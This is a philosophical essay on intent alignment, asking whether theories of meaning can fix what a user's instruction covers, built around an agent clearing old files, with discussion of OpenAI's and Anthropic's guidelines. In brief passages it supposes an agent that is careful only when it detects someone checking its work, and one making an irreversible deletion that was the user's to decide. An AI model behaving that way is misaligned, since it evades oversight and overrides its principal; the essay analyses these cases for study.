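The agents in the last two columns can disagree with each other as well as with Dana. Functions depend on what helped her ancestors, so an agent that served those functions would bring her sugar even if it was now bad for her. An agent that tried to increase her present fitness would withhold it. It might also arrange for her to donate eggs, or move her savings to her sister's children, because relatives share her genes. Dana never asked for any of this, and most people in her position would be horrified.

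The three agents would behave alike for many of her needs. All of them would bring her water when she was thirsty and wake her if the building was on fire. Someone who tested them only in such cases could easily miss that they had different aims, which is the danger in training that Hubinger and colleagues describe.

If an agent let the pills run out because it accepted a fitness theory of desire, it would be trying to do what Dana wants, as it understood wanting. On Christiano's de dicto reading, this might make it aligned, like the assistant who buys apples for someone who prefers oranges. But the assistant could correct his mistake by asking. Dana's objection wouldn't correct the agent, because its theory says people don't know what they want, so it would expect her to object. Learning more about her ancestors wouldn't help either, because the agent's mistake is in its theory of desire,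 not in its beliefs about them.

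## What an intention covers when the situation was never foreseen

An agent that served the wants Dana feels would clear the files she had in mind, which did not include the lawyers' folder because she had forgotten it. Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) has a simpler example. A woman asks a man to show the children a game, and he teaches them to gamble with dice. She protests that she didn't mean that sort of game. Wittgenstein asks whether she must have thought of excluding dice when she gave the order.

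It seems clear that she need not have. Most people would accept her protest as a report of what she meant, not as a change of mind. If the man had taught the children snap instead, she would probably have been content. So her intention seems to have allowed one game and excluded the other, though she had considered neither. The puzzle is what made it do so, and whether that also settles the case of Dana's folder, where a protest would be easier to doubt.

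### Words that run out and words that cover too much

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the term *open texture* in 1945. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, report his definition that a word has open texture if there could be something for which neither the word's established use nor any non-linguistic fact determines whether the word applies. Waismann imagined finding a cat next door that later grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after dying. Nothing that people have said or done with the word "cat" settles whether this would be a cat with extraordinary properties or a member of a new species. Margalit, in *Open Texture*, explains that no set of rules can fix how a word applies in every possible situation, because nobody can envisage them all.

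Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Heap" and "pink" are vague, since people already hesitate over when to use them. A stricter rule can remedy vagueness, such as an agreement to call a man tall if he is at least 1.835 metres. But Waismann thought that no rule could remove open texture. Chemists might define gold exactly by the light it emits, and then find a substance that passes every test for gold but also gives off a new kind of radiation. Ambiguity differs from both, because a word like "bank" has two established meanings and the hearer may only need to know which one the speaker had in mind.

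Philosophers have reached no consensus about which concepts are open-textured, as Vecht (2020) reports in *Open texture clarified*. Many think that a word like "gold" refers to a natural kind, whose boundaries scientists discover, so a strange new substance either is gold or isn't. Hanoch Ben-Yami, who traces Waismann's idea of open texture back to Wittgenstein, argues that Waismann did not properly separate questions about meaning from questions about what people can know.

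Simon Blackburn's example of "mother" is closer to Dana's case. The word isn't vague, but for most of history the woman who produced the egg also carried the child and usually raised it. Now that these can be three different women, Blackburn thinks it is fruitless to ask which is the real mother. Shapiro and Roberts suggest that such gaps often appear when something speakers took for granted turns out to be false. Dana may have assumed that nobody needs files past a certain age. If so, her concept of an old file may never have been specifically about age or specifically about need, and the two don't match in this folder.

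Open texture doesn't explain the dice, however, because gambling with dice is certainly a game. The word covers the case even though the speaker's meaning seems not to. *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park* (Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida, 2020) recounts a 1958 dispute between the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller that raised both problems. Hart imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. He thought it clearly excludes cars, but that people could argue about bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. Fuller replied by imagining patriots who want to put a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is as surely a vehicle as dicing is a game, but Fuller found it obvious that the rule allows the memorial. He concluded that wording never settles a case without the rule's purpose, which here might be to keep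 visitors safe.

### How people judge when wording and purpose diverge

Struchiner and colleagues treated the dispute as a question about how people actually understand rules. In their first study, 272 volunteers read that a restaurant owner had banned dogs after one disturbed customers, then judged whether several new cases broke the rule. Nearly all (96%) said that a misbehaving dog did, and 90% said the same of a quiet dog. Only 48% said it of a guide dog, although the volunteers were as sure that it was a dog as they were about the other two dogs. The figure was 23% for a cat and 7% for a goldfish.

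The second study used 200 volunteers and four rules, about shoes in a house, vehicles in a park, sleeping at a station and phones in class. For example, someone might ban shoes to keep his floor clean. A guest in brand-new shoes breaks the wording but leaves the floor clean, and a barefoot guest with muddy feet follows the wording but dirties the floor. The table gives the estimated share of people who would say the rule was broken.

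| | Wording broken | Wording not broken |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose defeated | 93% | 22% |
| Purpose not defeated | 62% | 4% |

Wording and purpose both mattered, but wording mattered more. About 38% of the volunteers let the purpose narrow the rule, and 22% let it widen the rule. The only exception to this pattern was the rule about vehicles in the park, apparently because the volunteers did not think a toy car was a vehicle.

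If Dana's purpose was to get rid of what nobody needs, the folder resembles the new shoes, since the wording covers it but deleting it would not serve the purpose. These results would then predict divided judgments about it, but they are only indirect evidence about Dana. The volunteers judged whether people had broken a rule, not what a speaker had meant, and the researchers told them the rule's purpose. The researchers recruited them through social media. About half of those in the second study had some legal training, though their answers followed the same pattern. Struchiner and colleagues also did not check whether the breaches of wording were more serious than the breaches of purpose.

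### Plus, quus and two sensible rules

The other argument of Kripke's sceptic, about finite past use, extends the problem beyond odd cases to every use of a word that someone has not yet made. Suppose a woman has never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. The sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant another function, *quus*:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57;
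x quus y = 5, otherwise.

Addition and quus give the same answer for every sum she has done, but for this new sum quus gives 5. She didn't have this sum in mind when she learned the word "plus", so no earlier thought about it settles which function she meant. If she once told herself to count the two groups together, the sceptic can ask what she meant by "count". Any instruction explaining how to follow that one would need interpreting too.

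Dana's past behavior raises the same problem. Suppose that in a dozen earlier clear-outs she deleted every file over five years old, and that none of those files mattered to a court case. Her deletions fit both the rule "delete files over five years old" and the rule "delete files over five years old unless lawyers need them". Nobody seriously thinks that anyone means quus, but both of Dana's rules are sensible. An answer to Kripke that excludes only contrived rules would therefore not settle which one she meant.

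### What Dana would say if someone asked

On a dispositional account, Dana's intention covers the folder if she would have said so when she gave the instruction. This works well for the dice, because the woman would surely have ruled out gambling if the man had asked. Kripke objected that what people would do doesn't settle what they should do, and also that people are disposed to make mistakes. They get long sums wrong, change right answers to wrong ones and accept wrong corrections from others, and some numbers are too large for anyone to add.

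Mistakes matter for the folder too. If the agent asked about it by its file name, Dana might say "delete it" without realising which folder it was. So the agent has to tell her something about it, and her answer will depend on what it tells her:

| What the agent tells Dana | Her likely answer |
|---|---|
| The folder is eight years old and nobody has opened it for years | Delete it |
| The lawyers need it for a court case | Keep it |
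| The lawyers need it, but they have their own copy | Delete it |
| The lawyers need it, and it contains an email that would embarrass her | Hard to predict |

The way a question is asked can also change people's judgments when the facts stay the same. In the fourth study by Struchiner and colleagues, 364 people judged only cases in which someone broke either a rule's wording or its purpose, but not both. Asked on a scale from 1 to 7 whether the person had broken the rule, they gave nearly the same average rating for breaking the wording (3.46) as for breaking the purpose (3.54). When the researchers also asked whether the person was morally to blame, the ratings for breaking the rule were 4.58 and 3.45. Struchiner and colleagues think that people who can express blame separately take the question about the rule to be about its wording. They compare this with a 1991 experiment in which people's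 ratings of their lives as a whole depended on whether they had just rated their marriage or dating life, and on how the researchers introduced the two questions.

People's judgments also depend on how long they have to answer. *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2025) describes a 2023 experiment in which some people had to answer within 4 seconds and others had to wait 15 seconds. The estimated effect of breaking the wording was 0.48 for the hurried group and 0.66 for the group that waited. The effect of defeating the purpose was 0.39 for the hurried group and 0.24 for the group that waited. If Dana is like them, she would lean more towards saving the folder when rushed and more towards the letter of her instruction after a pause. It would be odd if what she meant this morning depended on how busy she was when the agent asked.

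A defender could specify the right conditions for Dana's answer, for instance that she must be calm and fully informed. But if she learned that extra storage costs almost nothing, she might cancel the whole clear-out, which she did intend. Limiting her to facts about the folder would include the court case, but it would also include the embarrassing email. To exclude the email, the defender needs a view about which facts bear on what she meant, and her answer was supposed to provide that. Stampe had much the same trouble saying which conditions were normal.

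A more cautious version would count a case as settled only if the person would give the same answer however anyone asked. The woman would reject dice almost any way she was asked, so her intention excludes them. Dana's answers vary, so her intention would leave the question of the folder unsettled. This seems the most promising form of the dispositional answer, but it doesn't deal with mistakes that people make reliably, and somebody still has to say which ways of asking are fair.

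### The hoverfly's rule

Millikan (1990), in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, answers Kripke by appeal to biological purposes instead of dispositions. A male hoverfly hovers in one place and darts after passing females. To intercept a female he has to turn by an amount that depends on where her image falls on his retina and how fast it moves. The biologists Collett and Land found that the rule is

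turn = angle of the image − (1/10 × its angular velocity) ± 180°.

For an image 60° off centre that moves at 100° per second, the rule gives a turn of 130°. The fly presumably doesn't represent the rule anywhere, but following it is one of his biological purposes because that is how his ancestors caught females.

Suppose that no male has ever seen a female whose image moved at between 500° and 510° per second. The "quoverfly rule" is the same rule, except that under it the fly does nothing in that range. It fits every past success equally well. Millikan replies that conforming to the quoverfly rule doesn't explain the males' success, because the exception adds nothing to the explanation. Similarly, her coat keeps her warm because it is fur-lined, not because it is fur-lined and red. The plain rule therefore covers the untried speeds. At 505° per second, it requires a turn of about 170° for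 an image 60° off centre, though no male has ever made that turn in response to such an image.

Millikan then supposes that every male has a blind spot for those speeds and so doesn't react to them. The quoverfly rule now also fits what all males are disposed to do. But resting never helped a male find a mate, so a male that rests fails to follow his rule. Biological purpose thus sets a standard that a creature's dispositions can fail to meet, as Kripke had demanded.

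Millikan thinks the same is true of people, who acquire the purpose of adding, a derived function, through training in arithmetic. She leaves it to psychologists to explain how this learning works. She also assumes that the quoverfly rule is more complicated in itself, not just in our vocabulary. She openly takes for granted a difference between natural and artificial properties, and between laws and mere regularities. That seems a fair assumption for a naturalist, but her reply won't persuade a sceptic who rejects it.

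Even if Millikan's reply works against quus, it has more trouble with Dana. Millikan points out that the turning rule serves a further rule, "if you see a female, catch it". Male hoverflies also dart after pebbles and distant birds, and when they do, they follow the turning rule correctly but do not do what the further rule requires. Dana's practice of deleting files over five years old may similarly be a means of getting rid of files that nobody needs. If so, an agent that deletes the folder follows her practice but defeats its aim. On Millikan's theory the practice and the aim are both purposes, so the history determines whether the deletion fulfils each one.

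The end does not always take priority either. Rats that fall ill soon after eating something avoid that taste from then on. If a rat eats corn and then happens to fall ill from an infection, it acquires the purpose of avoiding corn, and Millikan accepts that it keeps this purpose even if it will starve without corn. By analogy, Dana could keep a purpose of deleting old files even in a case where deleting them harmed her. The agent is then left with its original question of whether her instruction expressed that purpose or the one behind it.

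### The goal behind the instruction

Fuller's approach was to ask what a rule is for. If Dana's instruction was for getting rid of useless files, the folder stays. But different goals could lie behind the same words:

| Dana's goal | Old folder the lawyers need | Large, useless video from last week |
|---|---|---|
| Free up space | Goes | Goes |
| Get rid of what nobody needs | Stays | Goes |
| Apply a five-year limit | Goes | Stays |

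Under two of these goals, the agent would delete last week's video, which Dana never called old. Most people would think this went beyond her instruction, and only 22% of the volunteers judged that defeating a rule's purpose was enough to break the rule. A cautious agent could therefore reasonably use the goal only to narrow what the wording covers, never to widen it. But the volunteers didn't draw so sharp a line, and nothing about goals themselves requires one.

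A theorist also has to say where the goal comes from. Struchiner and colleagues note that Fuller thought finding a rule's purpose was necessarily a normative task, so he was not looking for what the rule-maker had intended. This makes his version unsuitable for a purely factual target. Other legal theorists look for what the rule-maker intended, which would be a fact about Dana. But that goal is also an intention, and it has unforeseen cases too. For example, it may be unclear whether anybody "needs" the folder if the case will probably settle tomorrow.

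In the dice example, the immediate goal doesn't rule out dice, because if the woman wanted the children kept amused, dice would do that very well. Her separate concern about gambling, which she had all along but wasn't thinking about, counts against dice. People have many such concerns. An agent that treated all of them as part of every instruction would face the difficulty that adapted functions raised, which is that nobody could give a foolish instruction.

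### Extending the intention as a decision

Perhaps no answer is correct, because nothing about Dana this morning settled whether the folder should be removed. Waismann's account of words suggests this. According to Shapiro and Roberts, when a community meets a case that its word leaves open, it can decide the case either way, let the word develop two uses, or invent new terms such as "gestational mother". None of these is a discovery about what the old word meant. Hart similarly thought that judges have some choice about cases at the margin of a rule. On this view, when Dana hears about the court case and says "keep it", she is completing her intention rather than reporting it.

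This view is much more modest than Kripke's scepticism, which extends even to what someone means by "68 + 57". Dana's instruction still covers a ten-year-old lunch menu and excludes yesterday's contract. The view also explains why her answer about the folder would vary with the question, since she had no definite intention about it.

The main argument against the modest view is that people often blame a listener for misunderstanding in cases the speaker never considered. The man who taught the children to gamble can't excuse himself by saying that nobody had decided about dice. But the modest view doesn't have to say that every unconsidered case is open. The woman's standing concerns and firm dispositions may have ruled out dice without her ever thinking about them, and the folder may differ because Dana's concerns point both ways. The view needs an account of how firm a disposition must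 be to settle a case, and that boundary may itself be vague.

It also changes what an agent has done wrong. If Dana protests afterwards that she never meant *that* folder, but her intention had left the case open, her protest is a decision that came too late to make the deletion contrary to her intention. Großmann's worry about calling harmful results "unintended" in hindsight applies here. The agent may still deserve blame for making an irreversible choice that was Dana's to make, but that criticism depends on a norm about who gets to decide, not on what she meant.

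### Language models on cases nobody foresaw

When an agent can't ask, it has to predict, and some evidence suggests that language models predict people's judgements about rules well. Nunes and colleagues gave 115 people and several models the dog, shoe and vehicle cases, along with a matched set written after the models' training data ended. Wording and purpose influenced both the people and the models. In the new cases, people and every model gave the wording slightly less weight, a shared shift that is hard to explain by memorisation. In a later test of four smaller models, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, the median correlation between the models' average scores and people's was about 0.91. The correlation never fell below 0.77, even when the researchers reworded the instructions or reversed the answer scale. Longer reasoning usually had no detectable effect, although it led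 Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-oss to give purpose more weight.

Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) got a much less encouraging result in *Prompting from the bench*. They gave 15 models 138 insurance disputes that depend on a contested word, such as whether a satnav is a car "accessory", and asked about each dispute in nine forms. One form replaced "yes or no" with "no or yes", and another asked whether the person was *not* covered. These changes could reverse a model's conclusion, and the models agreed at best moderately with 1,338 people who judged the same disputes. Most of the models were openly available, with GPT-4 for comparison, so newer systems might do better. But the tasks also differ, because Nunes and colleagues averaged over cases built to separate wording from purpose, while a court or an agent needs a verdict on one disputed case.

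A high correlation with average opinion can also hide disagreement among people. In the first test by Nunes and colleagues, human scores for a given case had an average standard deviation of 1.16, compared with about 0.6 for Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o, even after the researchers adjusted the models' randomness to match people as closely as possible. For a case like the guide dog, where people split almost evenly, a model may give nearly the same answer every time. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses the American judge Kevin Newsom, who asked ChatGPT about the meaning of "landscaping" in an insurance dispute. Asking a model assumes that a capable one can supply the correct answer, which critics often question, and also that there is one correct answer. If Dana's intention didn't settle what to do with the folder, an agent that treated its model's consistent answer as her meaning would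 be making the decision for her, and she might not find out until the lawyers asked for the folder.

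## Can a theory of content give intent alignment a purely factual target?

Suppose one of these theories passes all five tests. For any folder on the shared drive, it would imply that Dana's intention this morning covered the folder, did not cover it, or left the question open. People who disagree about whether an agent did what she meant would have something to check. But the theory would also assign content to many of her other states, such as her habits, her hopes and her wish to stay out of legal trouble. An agent that tried to serve them all would often have to do incompatible things.

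### What an agent could serve

In 2020 Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, distinguished six things an AI might align with. It might do what a person instructs, what she intends, what her behaviour shows she prefers, what she would want if she were rational and informed, what is in her interest, or what she or her society thinks it morally ought to do. One could add the desires behind an intention, such as Dana's wish for a faster computer, since people don't always act on their desires.

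All of these usually call for the same action. They call for different actions if we compare the Dana who has forgotten the lawyers' folder with a Dana who remembers it and wants the evidence gone.

| What the agent serves | Dana has forgotten the folder | Dana remembers it and wants the evidence gone |
|---|---|---|
| Her words | Goes | Goes |
| Her intention | Whatever the theory of content implies | Goes |
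| The desires behind it | Probably stays, since one folder hardly affects her computer's speed | Depends on which desire is stronger |
| The preferences her past choices show | Stays if she has usually spared files that people need | The same, because her past is the same |
| What she would want if rational and informed | Probably stays | Depends on what "rational" requires |
| Her interests | Stays | Stays, since destroying evidence could ruin her |
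| Morality, as she or her society sees it | Stays | Stays |

A theory of content bears directly on only the first four rows. The preference Dana would have if she were informed is hypothetical. A theory could explain what it would be about, but someone would still have to choose which facts she learns and define "rational". Her interests, which aren't about anything, depend on what is good for her, and a theory of content does not specify that.

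Christiano defines alignment in terms of what the operator *wants*, which excludes morality and her interests. But "wants" could still refer to any of the four rows between her words and her interests.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic choose

OpenAI revised its Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave, on 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes the company calling faithfulness to human intent "the foundation of this approach". According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models have to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement where their instructions don't cover the situation. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the intentions are those of users, developers and OpenAI itself, and that OpenAI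 admits its current models don't yet fully reflect the new text.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage in which OpenAI rejects two extremes. A model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases that users didn't foresee. A model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the user's judgement with its own. OpenAI wants the model to consider how the user might respond to relevant information or more time to think, and to raise these points when appropriate. But the model must not treat its prediction of what the user would decide as a decision the user has already made. In Gabriel's terms, OpenAI makes intention the target and treats informed preference only as a reason to speak up.

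Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes several of the Spec's examples. Someone asks ChatGPT to stop him from ordering sweets on impulse, and later asks it for a chocolate fondant. ChatGPT should ask whether he wants to make an exception, and place the order if he does. If he wants cupcakes for his child's class, it shouldn't ask, because although cupcakes are sweets, stopping him from buying these would not serve the purpose of his original request.

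The user's interests get less weight. An agent booking a business trip to London has to stay within a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour limit, even if exceeding them would benefit the user. In another example, a user tells ChatGPT to get a $150 flight-change fee cancelled by any means, and the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers. ChatGPT may not invent a death in the family. It has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user is willing to pay. The words "by any means" include lying, and the user may even have meant them to, but the ban on lying comes from OpenAI's commitment to honesty and applies whatever the user meant.

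In its 2026 constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to attend to people's underlying goals and unstated standards, to respect their right to decide matters within their own purview, and to care about their long-term wellbeing. These correspond to several rows of the table. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue, and the contrast seems to hold here, since Anthropic leaves more of the choice between rows to Claude's judgement in each case.

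An agent that followed either document would probably refuse to destroy evidence that Dana remembered. But it would refuse because of the developers' rules about harm and the law, not because of anything Dana meant.

Mowshowitz also complains that many of the Spec's new examples have overdetermined answers and so teach little about difficult cases. As the table suggests, if a person's words, intention and interests all favour the same action in an example, a model can't learn from it which of them to serve when they conflict.

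### Is the choice of level normative?

Two engineers could agree about everything that Dana's states are about and still disagree about whether the agent should follow her intention or what she would want if she knew more. No further discovery about content would settle this, because they disagree about how to treat people. OpenAI's reasons also concern how to treat people, since it objects that a model that decides for them undermines their agency and risks paternalism. Someone who cared less about agency and more about wellbeing could accept the same facts and choose a different target. Gabriel also concluded that the technical and normative sides of alignment are interrelated.

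On the other side, one can argue that choosing what to measure is not a moral judgement. An engineer who builds a thermometer instead of a barometer makes no claim about what anyone ought to do, and the readings of both instruments are factual. "Intent alignment" names one relation between an AI and a person, and people who care more about her interests can name another. A company may also choose intent alignment for purely practical reasons. If it wants to sell agents and customers want agents that respect their intentions, any "ought" comes from the company's own wants, as it did for the person who wanted to make a hut habitable.

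This argument succeeds for the definition, but a released agent has to act on some row, and its choice affects people who had no say in it. The company picked a row because it wants customers, but that doesn't show that Dana's colleagues, or the people on the other side of the court case, have no grounds for complaint.

A better reply is to let Dana choose. How literally she wants an agent to take her is another fact about her, and the man who asked for help with sweets made such a choice. But her answer can also be read by its words, by the intention behind it, or by what she would say if she were better informed. If she says "Just do what I tell you", the agent has to decide how literally to take *that*. According to the passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI applies the same approach to its own instructions, including those in the Spec. Each further question about Dana may have a factual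 answer, but somebody has to decide which question to stop at.

Dana isn't the only principal, either. OpenAI gives every instruction an authority level and tells its models to put the letter and spirit of higher-authority instructions first. In the new version, it moved the rule about controlling side effects from the level that only OpenAI sets to one that users can override, a change Mowshowitz regrets. We could use a theory of content to work out what OpenAI, Dana's employer and Dana each mean, but not to decide who should prevail when they disagree.

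So choosing a level for an agent that will act in the world does seem to be a normative decision, but the target need not be normative. Once someone has chosen Dana's intention, whether the agent is trying to fulfil it can still be a factual question.

### The thermostat and its setting

Dana wants her office at 21°C but turns the thermostat to 24 by mistake, and the room warms to 24. A thermometer can show whether the room matches the setting. Whether the setting matches what Dana meant depends on the content of her intention, which a successful theory of content would explain. Whether the office should be at 21°C depends on other things, such as the heating bill and a colleague who feels the cold. Someone who thinks no office should be warmer than 18°C can still agree with Dana that the thermostat works and that she set it to the wrong temperature.

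If Dana remembers the folder and wants the evidence gone, an agent that deletes the folder does what she means, though most people would say it ought not to. So whether an AI does what she means can be a factual question even if whether it ought to is not.

People may call an AI misaligned partly to say that somebody should fix it, but we can avoid that implication by replacing the word with its definition, as we could with "supposed to" in theories of function. The claim that the agent is not trying to do what Dana means is true or false, and it doesn't suggest that anyone should do anything about it.

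A more serious objection is that a theory of what someone *meant* can provide a yes-or-no standard, but it can't rank failures without help from other rows of the table. Everyone can agree that the thermostat does worse when it is three degrees off than when it is one degree off. But suppose Dana meant an agent to delete 100 old files and keep the folder. Agent A deletes all 100 and the folder as well. Agent B deletes 80 and keeps the folder. A has made one mistake and B has made 20, but nearly everyone would say that B came closer to doing what she wanted. That verdict requires weighting the mistakes. The weights could come from how much Dana minds each one, which is a fact about her, but this brings in the desires behind her intention and the problem of finding a unit for them.

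The comparison with a thermostat also fails in one respect. If someone knocked the dial and it happened to land on 21, Dana would get the temperature she wanted, but the thermostat would not be trying to give her what she wanted. Christiano's definition requires the agent to have a goal with its own content, and that content has to match what Dana wants.

### What training can make an AI's states about

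One way to explain an AI's content is to treat training as a kind of selection, as Garson and Papineau treat learning in the brain. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the connections in a network so that its outputs score better. Suppose that one of the agent's internal states occurs mostly when somebody is using a file, and that outputs that draw on this state score better. Training then strengthens the connections that produce and use it. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, reports that several philosophers think such a state acquires the function of representing what it carried information about, here whether anyone is using the file. ("Etiological" functions are those that come from a thing's history.)

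In 2021, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argued that what an AI's states are about depends on facts outside the system, including its history, but that philosophers have to remove the features peculiar to humans from their theories of content before applying them to machines. A language model that learns only to predict the next word may have states that represent only words. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that later training on human feedback can give those states the right historical connection to the world, so that they represent things as well as words.

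This could answer the earlier question of whether an agent's state tracks what Dana typed or what she wished. Suppose developers rate an agent on 1,000 requests, and in 20 of them the words don't match what the person wanted. For example, someone typed "the shared drive" but meant her own. The state's function is to track people's wishes if the raters rewarded the agent for doing what people wanted, and to track the text if they rewarded it for doing what people typed. Either way, one could also argue that the state's function is to track whatever pleases the raters, since training favoured that too.

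All this concerns states that work like beliefs, and an agent's goal is harder to account for. Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein argued in 2024 that language models meet key conditions for having representations under causal, informational, structural and teleosemantic theories. But they found the evidence inconclusive on whether the models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs, desires and intentions require.

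In *Dialogue on What It Means For Something to Have A Function/Purpose*, Ramana, Steve and John try to identify a system's purpose from its present state, without relying on its history. John suggests that something shows signs of purpose if the shortest program that generates it works by maximising some objective. His example is a network trained to play Go, which would take far fewer bits to describe as the result of training on a certain score than connection by connection. Steve worries that the result may depend on what the observer already knows. Even if it doesn't, the short description would name the score the network was trained on, which Hubinger and colleagues warned can differ from the network's own goal. Ramana also notes that what an optimisation process produces may or may not have goals itself.

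### Content from designers and users

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* proposes instead that people's intentions determine what an AI's states represent. An AI system has the *deployment function* of doing X if agents design, deploy or use it to do X. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has that function even if it was trained only to predict text. A component has the function of doing F if doing F is how it contributes to the system's deployment function.

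Hurshman argued in 2024 that the parts of an opaque neural network can't get functions from anyone's intentions, because the engineers don't know what the parts do. The abstract gives Roman concrete as an example against this reasoning. The concrete is unusually durable in seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans couldn't have conceived of these structures, but forming them was still the minerals' function, because that was how the minerals contributed to what the Romans wanted from the concrete.

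The proposal allows for error. If a component of the agent has the function of carrying information about whether a file is in use and fails to do so, it misrepresents the file. The proposal also suits researchers who look inside AI models, since they usually want to know how the parts contribute to what people use the model for now, not what they contributed during training.

The abstract calls a system's function "genuinely normative" because the system is supposed to behave in a certain way. This is harmless if it means only that somebody intends the behaviour and the system can fail to produce it. But if it meant that the system *ought* to behave that way, an agent that a thief used to empty bank accounts would do wrong whenever it failed to steal.

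As with the trackpad's function, explaining content in general by people's intentions would be circular, since intentions already have content. But there's no circle if Dana's intention gets its content from learning or selection and the agent's state gets its content from hers. The state's content is then derived, like a hammer's purpose. In the dialogue with Ramana and colleagues, Steve asks whether a hammer gains a new function if its owner starts using it only as a doorstop, and thinks most philosophers would say it just depends on our intentions. Similarly, an agent's contents would change when people put it to a new use, even if nothing inside it changed. And if Dana's intention didn't settle the case of the folder, nothing the agent derived from it could settle it either.

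A worse circle appears if we extend the proposal to the agent's goals:

1. An agent's goal is whatever its designers, deployers or users intend it to pursue.
2. An agent is aligned if its goal matches what those people intend.
3. So every agent is aligned.

An agent could still malfunction, but it could never have the wrong goal. If it read the lawyers' emails and deleted the folder anyway, it would have the right goal and have failed to carry it out. Steve recalls, though he isn't sure he remembers correctly, a lecture in which Peter Railton contrasted real norms with an old computer version of solitaire. The program returns any card the player puts in the wrong place, so the player can't break the rules, and Steve suggests that such a system has no norms. An alignment standard would be empty in the same way if no agent's goal could fail to meet it.

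The abstract doesn't claim to explain goals, and a defender could limit deployment functions to what a state is *about*. Whether the state is a goal or a belief would then depend on how it steers the agent's behaviour, much as in Fodor's account. But this would leave some of the states that matter most for alignment without content. Suppose training has left the agent with a component that detects whether anybody is checking its work, and the agent is careful only when somebody is. The component contributes nothing to what people use the agent for, so it has no deployment function and represents nothing. On the training-history view, it represents that somebody is checking, because being careful at those times earned better scores. A safety researcher would want to know that, and the abstract itself lists predicting failures among the aims of such research. So we seem to need the training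 history to describe the parts of a system that don't do what people want, though deployment functions may suit the rest.

### Demski's optimised symbols

The alignment researcher Abram Demski uses "teleosemantics" more broadly, to cover optimisation of any kind and not only natural selection. On his account, a symbol means whatever something has optimised it to reflect accurately. He begins by comparing a belief to a map. A map and a town carry equal information about each other, so information alone can't explain why the map is about the town and not the reverse. Optimisation can, because the mapmaker adjusted the map to fit the town.

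The optimiser may be one person or a whole community. If a liar claims to be very wealthy, he chooses his words for their effect on his listeners, not for accuracy, so his use of them gives them no meaning in Demski's sense. The words still mean that he is very wealthy because speakers of the language correct each other's mistakes and discourage lying. Meaning is therefore always relative to some optimiser, and "old file" could mean one thing for Dana and another for her office. Demski suggests that one goal of research on AI transparency is working out how AI systems could join such a community, whose members give each other reasons and hold each other to accuracy.

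This is an account of statements. A statement is supposed to fit the world, whereas an instruction succeeds when the world comes to fit it. Philosophers call this difference *direction of fit*. When a reader pointed this out, Demski agreed that a full account should cover both statements and instructions. He said he had been thinking of maps and expected statements to be somewhat easier. His theory therefore doesn't yet cover Dana's instruction. Treating the instruction as an accurate report of her intention doesn't solve the problem, because the purpose of the intention is also to change the drive, so it has the same direction of fit as the instruction. Papineau's theory, which begins with desires, might fill this gap.

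Demski later tried to explain what it is for one agent to see another as an optimiser. Alice *endorses* Bob's beliefs about a claim X if

P_Alice(X | Bob's probability for X is p) = p.

For example, suppose Bob has looked at a coin that Alice hasn't seen. If she learns that he is 99% sure it landed heads, she becomes 99% sure too. The definition extends to choices. Alice sees Bob as pursuing a goal if she would copy his choice were she pursuing that goal herself. Whether she would copy it is a fact about Alice as well as Bob. A chess master wouldn't copy a beginner's moves and so might not see him as trying to win. Demski's answer is to take the viewpoint of a more limited observer. Someone then has to choose that observer, just as interpretationists have to choose their standards.

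The case that matters most for alignment is when Bob is an AI and the goal is Alice's own. If she would endorse whatever it did for her, she might even be content to let it change her mind. But people can welcome corrupting influences and resent good ones, as a child may resent the homework that later makes her love mathematics. Demski therefore adds the notion of *legitimacy*, which relates to endorsement as goodness relates to a person's preferences. He thinks developers would ideally want an AI aligned with legitimacy, but can only aim at some form of endorsement and hope that it is close enough. He argues that it would be wrong to deliberately build a superintelligent AI to override people's endorsement in the name of legitimacy, because the builder would be imposing their own guess about values on everyone else. He stops at endorsement, as OpenAI stops at intention, because of a view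 about how developers ought to treat people.
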